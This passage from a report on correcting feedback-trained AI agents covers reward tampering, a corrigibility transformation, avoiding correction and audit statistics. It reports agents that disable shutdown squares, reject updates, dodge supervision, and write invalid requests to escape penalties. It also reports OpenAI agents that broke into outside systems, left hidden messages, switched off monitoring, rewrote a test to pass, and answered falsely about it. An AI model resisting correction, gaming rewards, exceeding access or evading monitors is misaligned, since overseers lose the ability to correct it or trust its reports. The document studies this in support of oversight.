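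Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the agent can push or throw these blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
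| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the act taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate of accidental bumps. The agents with ordinary approval looked only one step ahead, as MONA agents do, and tampered only when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples. (These are the results for one training algorithm. With another, Q-learning, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%.)

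The detector seemed excellent when the researchers tested it on an agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and got past the detector in 46% of episodes.

These results depend on very good feedback. A program supplied the approval over roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. The method also assumes that the overseer can predict an act's long-term effects, and she has to do this for acts that nobody carried out.

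The guarantee holds only if tampering adds the same amount to every rating, but manipulating a person can change which act she prefers. In Christiano's earlier example, the overseer rates doing nothing (NULL) at 0.8 and manipulating her (HACK) at 0, but once manipulated she rates NULL at 0 and HACK at 1. With decoupled approval, the result depends on how often the agent already manipulates her. If the effect wears off before the next question and the agent manipulates her 5% of the time, NULL averages 0.76 and HACK 0.05, so the agent learns to stop. At 60%, NULL averages 0.32 and HACK 0.6, so the agent learns to manipulate her more. The two averages are equal at about 44%, the same threshold as for the approval-directed agent described earlier.

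Uesato and colleagues call such acts self-aggrandizing. They suspect, but haven't proved, that decoupled approval still works when the agent seldom chooses these acts. If they are right, developers should use it from the start of training, because an agent that already manipulates people most of the time could get worse.

### Rewarding the agent as if no correction were coming

An agent's goal is corrigible if it gives the agent no reason to avoid being corrected or shut down through the proper channels. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a way to turn a goal into a corrigible one that leads to the same behaviour until a correction arrives:

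1. Estimate the total reward that each act would lead to under the original goal.
2. Attach a free choice to every act, so that the agent can either accept or reject any correction that arrives.
3. Reward the act immediately with the total it would lead to if the agent rejected corrections, whether or not the agent does reject them.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, if the agent accepts corrections.
5. Set the discount factor to 0, so that the agent considers only this immediate reward.

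The new reward for an act *a* in situation *s* is therefore

Q(s, a, reject) + δ if the agent accepts corrections

Q(s, a, reject) if it rejects them

where Q is the estimated total from the first step. With δ = 0.5, the storage agent's choice before the first of its ten folders looks like this:

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on and accept the correction | 16 | 30.5 |
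| Carry on and reject it | 30 | 30 |
| Pay 1 to block it, with "accept" selected | 29 | 29.5 |
| Pay 1 to block it, with "reject" selected | 29 | 29 |

The agent can reject the correction under the original goal without losing reward, so it has no reason to give up reward to block it. The bonus makes it accept under the transformed goal. Errors in the estimate don't change this, because the estimate is the same whether the agent accepts or rejects. The 30 in the table is also the reward the change-blind agent expected. Hudson puts that forecast into the reward, so the agent doesn't need a false belief about its future.

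The agent's original goal must not include avoiding corrections for its own sake. The claim that the agent loses no performance also assumes that the environment responds to its acts the same way whatever goal the agent has. Blocking must lower the agent's score. If it didn't, carrying on and blocking would both score 30.5, and the agent might do either. A company should therefore put the retraining system where the agent can't easily interfere with it.

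The developers also have to build a working way for the agent to refuse correction, then rely on a bonus to keep the agent from using it. Hudson's first experiment shows what can happen when the agent has no way to refuse. An agent in a grid had to cross two squares to reach a goal, and each square shut it down 90% of the time. One shutdown was legitimate and the other wasn't, and the agent could disable either square by pressing a button. Agents trained on the transformed goal accepted the legitimate shutdown in 89 to 92% of runs, about as often as the signal came. No other version accepted it in more than 10%. Agents that had no way to refuse shutdown mostly disabled the square before crossing it.

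In the second experiment, an agent earned rewards for picking ripe and unripe fruit. If it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it usually received an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. The standard agent rejected about 95% of these updates. An agent that couldn't reject them avoided supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, it picked 0.3 supervised fruit per episode, compared with 7.8 for the standard agent. The agent with the transformed goal picked fruit regardless of supervision and accepted 95 to 98% of the updates.

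On the shared drive, an agent that can't refuse correction might similarly delete only the folders of people who don't complain. Rewarding the agent for accepting correction causes a different problem. When Hudson gave a large reward for accepting updates, the agent often passed up ripe fruit next to it and went looking for supervised fruit. A storage agent might delete folders to provoke complaints.

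Hudson also considers agents that create other agents. The storage agent could write a script that deletes old folders every Friday and keeps running after developers correct the agent. The proposed extension penalises the creation of anything that can't itself be corrected, and lets the agent reject corrections to its creations as well as to itself, so the same bonus covers both. Developers would have to define which acts create another agent, which is hard when any script might count.

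Hudson describes the results as preliminary, and the method still needs testing on large language models. The transformation also leaves the agent's other behaviour unchanged, so the agent still deletes three folders before the correction takes effect and has no particular reason to tell anyone that it needs correcting.

### Avoiding situations that would lead to a correction

The agent that avoided supervised fruit had learned to do so by trial and error, but a more capable agent could do it deliberately. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". It is one of the two exceptions to his claim that bad acts usually correct themselves. The agent has to understand how its training works, but it doesn't have to tamper with its reward model or deceive anyone.

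For example, a storage agent that favours deletion might volunteer to manage the folders of people who have left the company. Nobody would complain about the deletions, so its reward model would never change. Its operator could see this as a sensible choice of work.

Byrnes expects most advanced agents to resist changes to their goals by default, because an agent with plans for the distant future will carry them out only if it keeps wanting to. He compares such an agent to a man in the middle of a years-long campaign for nuclear disarmament, who would refuse a drug that made him blissfully content with the world as it is. But he doesn't think resistance is inevitable. People often welcome changes in what they want as they get older, and an agent could have other desires that lead it to accept correction or even seek it out.

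The same avoidance can preserve good values. Suppose the storage agent has learned to keep project folders, and a manager offers it a month's work scored only on free space. Accepting would teach it to delete the folders, so developers would be glad if it refused. Byrnes argues that this protection could matter a great deal, because an agent that keeps learning from a flawed reward function keeps getting better at exploiting the flaws. If the function rewards positive human feedback, for example, the agent could eventually learn to get it by threatening people.

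Stopping the learning also causes problems. The goals an agent preserves depend on what it happened to learn first, which could depend on its training environment or even on a random number. Also, a goal such as "be helpful" loosely combines several ideas that may conflict in a situation nobody anticipated, and an agent that no longer learns from people may resolve the conflict badly. One reader of the post was more optimistic, and argued that current language models already reason well about unfamiliar moral questions. Byrnes says he has no solution that avoids both kinds of failure.

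The operator of a storage agent can at least stop it from choosing its own work. If the operator assigns folders at random, the agent will regularly deal with owners who complain, and it can't avoid them to keep its reward model unchanged. But random assignment could also give a well-trained agent a job scored only on free space, so someone should check how each job is scored before the agent starts learning from it.

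## Measuring the delay and checking that the correction holds

The corrected storage agent goes into service on day 22. Its operator wants to know which part of those 22 days to shorten and whether the agent has stopped deleting old project folders.

### Measuring each part of the delay

The operator needs a date for each stage between the deletion and the changed behaviour. The time between consecutive dates is the length of that part of the delay.

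| Part of the delay | Where the end date comes from | Days in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | The owner's answer to "When did you first miss it?" | 5 |
| Reporting | The date of her complaint | 1 |
| Labelling | The date on the new label | 2 |
| Retraining | The training record | 12 |
| Release | The new version's first entry in the agent's log | 2 |

Most companies already record everything here except the day the owner noticed, so the complaint form has to ask for it. Without that date, the operator sees only a six-day gap and can't tell whether owners are slow to look for their files or slow to complain. If several copies of the agent are running, the delay ends when the last copy switches to the new version.

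The average delay comes out too short when it's calculated from recent deletions. Suppose half of the owners who object do so after 5 days and the other half after 60. An operator who looks only at the past month's deletions will miss all the 60-day complaints and report an average of 5 days, when the true average is 32.5. It's safer to use only deletions that are at least 90 days old, and to report the delay for the slowest tenth of complaints as well as the average.

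### How late objections have been in practice

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the behaviour was wrong, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The correction took about five days from the start of the release, including three days to notice the problem. It was quick partly because OpenAI could go back to an acceptable older version without retraining anything first.

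The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the few users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured flattery. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier post in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This is the closest of the recorded cases to the storage agent's problem, though OpenAI describes a poor mix of reward signals and doesn't say that any reward model was outdated.

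A much longer delay followed when an experimental OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent opened the files early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in the United States). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails that a minister later released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the act, and the company emailed the agency responsible 29 days later, on 10 September. The agency's staff read the email the next day and confirmed the problem on 15 September, 88 days after the agent opened the files.

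IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the incident only because it had started to review earlier training and test runs after a different incident. The Australian government had the most reason to object but didn't know about the incident. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, and it apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for how it handled the response.

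A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, prompted the review. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test first got into its systems on 11 July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, a security alert at OpenAI went off on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the two on 20 July. For four days, nobody at OpenAI had matched the public objection to its own agents. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials and heard that they no longer worked.

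The delay was nine days from the break-in and about eight weeks from the first warning. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent leaving messages for other agents and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know about the message board. An operator who treats a problem as detected once the first employee sees something odd would miss most of this delay.

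| OpenAI incident in 2026 | Days until the company noticed | Days until it told outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files on the Medicare site, 19 June | 54 | 83 |
| Payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, 26 June | 67 to 96 | About 110 |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July | 9 | 10 |
| Monitoring alerts switched off, 3 October | 0 | 17 |
| Monitoring removed from code, 6 October | 0 | 14 |

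*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the wallet payment and counts 19 incidents on the company's disclosure page by mid-October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (Mynavi News, 2026) describes the two October incidents, in which coding agents weakened a system for detecting misbehaviour. Staff noticed both on the same day. If they hadn't, the weakened system would have made the next misbehaving agent harder to notice too.

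Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, has collected 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first act to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). That figure is probably too low because it leaves out incidents that nobody has found or disclosed yet.

These incidents show how late human objections can come, but no source shows that an outdated reward model caused any of them. OpenAI blames the Hugging Face break-in on cheating for reward, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents that adopted each other's goals. It also found that training had reinforced some elaborate cheating. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher quoted by Forlini, suspects that scoring programs rewarded cheating they couldn't detect. That would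 be a fault in the scoring, but nobody has said that the scores came from a model of human approval. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI has no satisfying explanation yet for the October incidents.

### Retraining every five hours

Some companies have made the retraining part of the delay very short. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026; discussed that month in AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge*) describes how Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, and updates the model's weights. It then runs tests and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. A full cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live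 users, the agent's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. It has to write a request in the correct format to read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first threw away examples with invalid requests. Because those examples never counted against it, Composer began to write invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

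Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Without a fix, it would have made edits much less often. Jackson and colleagues caught this through monitoring and changed the reward. The storage agent would have the same incentive if it lost 10 points for a complaint and none for asking a question.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the rewards come from real users, who complain when the agent doesn't do its job, so each attempt to cheat works like a bug report. This is convincing for faults that users notice quickly, and Composer's users usually react within an hour. It is less convincing for a deleted folder that nobody misses for five days. Cursor expects its feedback to slow down as agents take on longer tasks, and says it is adapting the method.

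### Whether the agent still deletes project folders

To check for recurrence, the operator looks in the log for every old project folder that the corrected agent came across and could have deleted. Each one is an opportunity. If the agent deletes such folders at a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing no deletions in *n* independent opportunities is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, with 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

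p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*, the rule of thumb used earlier for objections, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Opportunities without a deletion | True rate is probably below | Days needed at two a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 18% | 8 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 |

Sixty opportunities without a deletion therefore put the rate below about 5%, and they take 30 days to collect. If the agent used to delete nearly every such folder, that is good evidence that the correction had some effect. But a rate just under 5% would still mean a deletion roughly every ten days.

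A single deletion among the 60 raises the limit to 7.7%, and the operator would need 93 opportunities with only one deletion to get below 5%. The operator should choose the number of opportunities before starting, because extending the audit until the result looks good will pass too many agents that haven't improved.

The calculation assumes that the opportunities are independent. If the 60 folders are six batches of ten near-identical ones, and the agent treats each batch alike, the operator has only six opportunities and the limit is 39%. The operator also has to count deletions from the log. Counting complaints instead would mean waiting at least another five days, because any deletion in the last five days of the audit won't have led to a complaint yet.

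Fast retraining makes this audit impossible on live work. If a new version is released every five hours and old project folders come up twice a day, each version handles fewer than one of them on average. The operator can instead save 60 varied cases, keep them out of the training data, and run every new version on them before release. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI similarly added tests for flattery to its release process.

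Such a test should use the same instructions, tools and safeguards as the agent has in deployment, because a good result in one set-up is weak evidence about another. In tests after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the ordinary ChatGPT set-up.

Each test should also start in a fresh session, because an agent that apologises and behaves well for the rest of one conversation may not remember any of it in the next. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case from NordLayer, a security company, in which a coding assistant exposed a firm's passwords in ten separate sessions over three weeks. At one point the assistant admitted the mistake and recommended replacing the passwords.

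The agent must not be able to change the tests or the log. In the incident of 6 October, an agent rewrote a test so that it checked that monitoring was absent instead of present. Mynavi News reports that when someone later asked whether the monitoring was still there, the main agent gave an answer that OpenAI calls false. The storage operator should inspect the drive directly rather than rely on the agent's summary.

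### Whether a similar act has replaced the deletion

The agent might stop deleting project folders and start emptying them. Suppose the corrected reward model scores DELETE at −10 and KEEP at +1, but still scores "remove the contents and leave the folder" at +2.9, because nobody has objected to it. The agent chooses that action, and the recurrence check finds no deleted folders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, calls this the nearest unblocked strategy. When people forbid an agent's preferred way of reaching a goal, its next choice is often a close variant that the prohibition doesn't cover.

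OpenAI's attempt to contain its agents before the Hugging Face break-in shows the same pattern, though OpenAI was using security measures rather than a corrected reward. By 8 July, OpenAI had rebuilt the service the agents were misusing, cancelled their credentials and tightened access. On the same day, agents regained internet access and set up a new message board in a different form.

Operators can test the variants they think of, such as moving a folder to a bin that purges itself, overwriting its files, or packing them into an archive the owner can't open. But a list will always be incomplete, so it's better to check whether the owner can still open everything she could open before, a week after the agent has dealt with a folder. If she can for 60 folders in a row, the 5% limit applies to all the ways of losing files combined, including ones nobody listed.

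Measuring outcomes also reveals when an agent has stopped the corrected behavior but is causing most of the same damage another way. For example, recorded deletions might fall from 60 in the month before the correction to zero in the month after, while the number of project folders whose contents owners lost falls only from 60 to 50.

### Whether the agent now refuses acceptable acts

An agent that deletes nothing passes both of these checks. Few owners will report a folder that should have been deleted but wasn't, so the operator has to test for this problem.

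One way is to collect 100 folders that everyone agrees should go, such as temporary files and old installers, and run the old and new versions of the agent on copies of them. If the old version deletes 95 and the new one deletes 70, the rate has fallen by 25 percentage points. The 95% margin of error, if each version gets its own random sample, is about 10 points either way, so the fall is real. A drop from 95 to 90 would be within the margin of about 7 points, and the operator would need more folders to be sure of it. (Running both versions on the same folders, as here, usually gives a narrower margin.)

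The operator should count questions separately from refusals. Composer didn't refuse to edit code, and each of its questions may have looked sensible to the person who received it. The problem showed up in the overall rate of editing. For the storage agent, the equivalent sign would be a sudden rise in questions about temporary files.

### Whether the reward model predicts later objections

These checks look at behaviour. To find out whether the reward model itself is still outdated, developers can test whether it would have predicted objections that it hadn't yet seen:

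1. They choose a cut-off date, such as 1 March.
2. They train a reward model on the labels that had reached the company by that date.
3. They score every deletion that the agent carried out in March.
4. They wait until the end of May, so that slow owners have had time to notice.
5. They compare the scores with the objections that came.

The split between training and test data should follow the date each label arrived, not the date of the act. If an owner complained in April about a deletion in February, a training set that ends on 1 March must exclude her objection, because nobody had it by then. Developers often split their data at random instead, which makes the model look better than it is. After a reorganisation, for example, some complaints about the affected folders would land in the training data and others in the test data, so the model would be tested on a pattern it had already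 been trained on.

Suppose the agent carried out 1,000 deletions in March and people objected to 20 of them. For each reward model, the developers take the 100 deletions it scored lowest and count how many of the 20 are among them. A random 100 would include about 2. If the older model catches 3 and the corrected one catches 14, the correction has clearly helped. With only 20 objections, though, the corrected model's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

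The test covers only the kinds of deletion that the agent was still carrying out. Once the agent keeps all old project folders, people will have no new objections about them, so the test will show no errors even if the model starts scoring them wrongly again. Asking people to judge randomly chosen cases can fill some of that gap.

OpenAI's claim about its monitoring is an example of why the cut-off is needed. The company says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve how the monitor spots that kind of behaviour. A fairer test would run the monitor as it stood at the start of July on what the agents did next.

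### Why a clean audit says little about rare, irreversible acts

Suppose the corrected agent still permanently deletes a folder once in every 1,000 opportunities. An audit of 60 opportunities would have a 94% chance (0.999⁶⁰) of finding no such deletions. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the operator would need about 3,000 opportunities without a permanent deletion, which would take just over four years at two a day.

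A limit of 5% is also too high for permanent deletions, because the earlier rule allows them without approval only if owners would reject fewer than 0.2% of them. An operator who has seen 60 clean opportunities should therefore still require approval. The audit can find an unwanted deletion only after it has happened, when the owner can no longer undo it.

Running the agent on a copy of the drive partly solves this problem, since developers can create 3,000 opportunities in a day without anyone losing a file. But they can include only situations they have seen or imagined. An agent that has never merged the departments' drives could pass all 3,000 cases and still merge them the first time that looks like the best way to free space.
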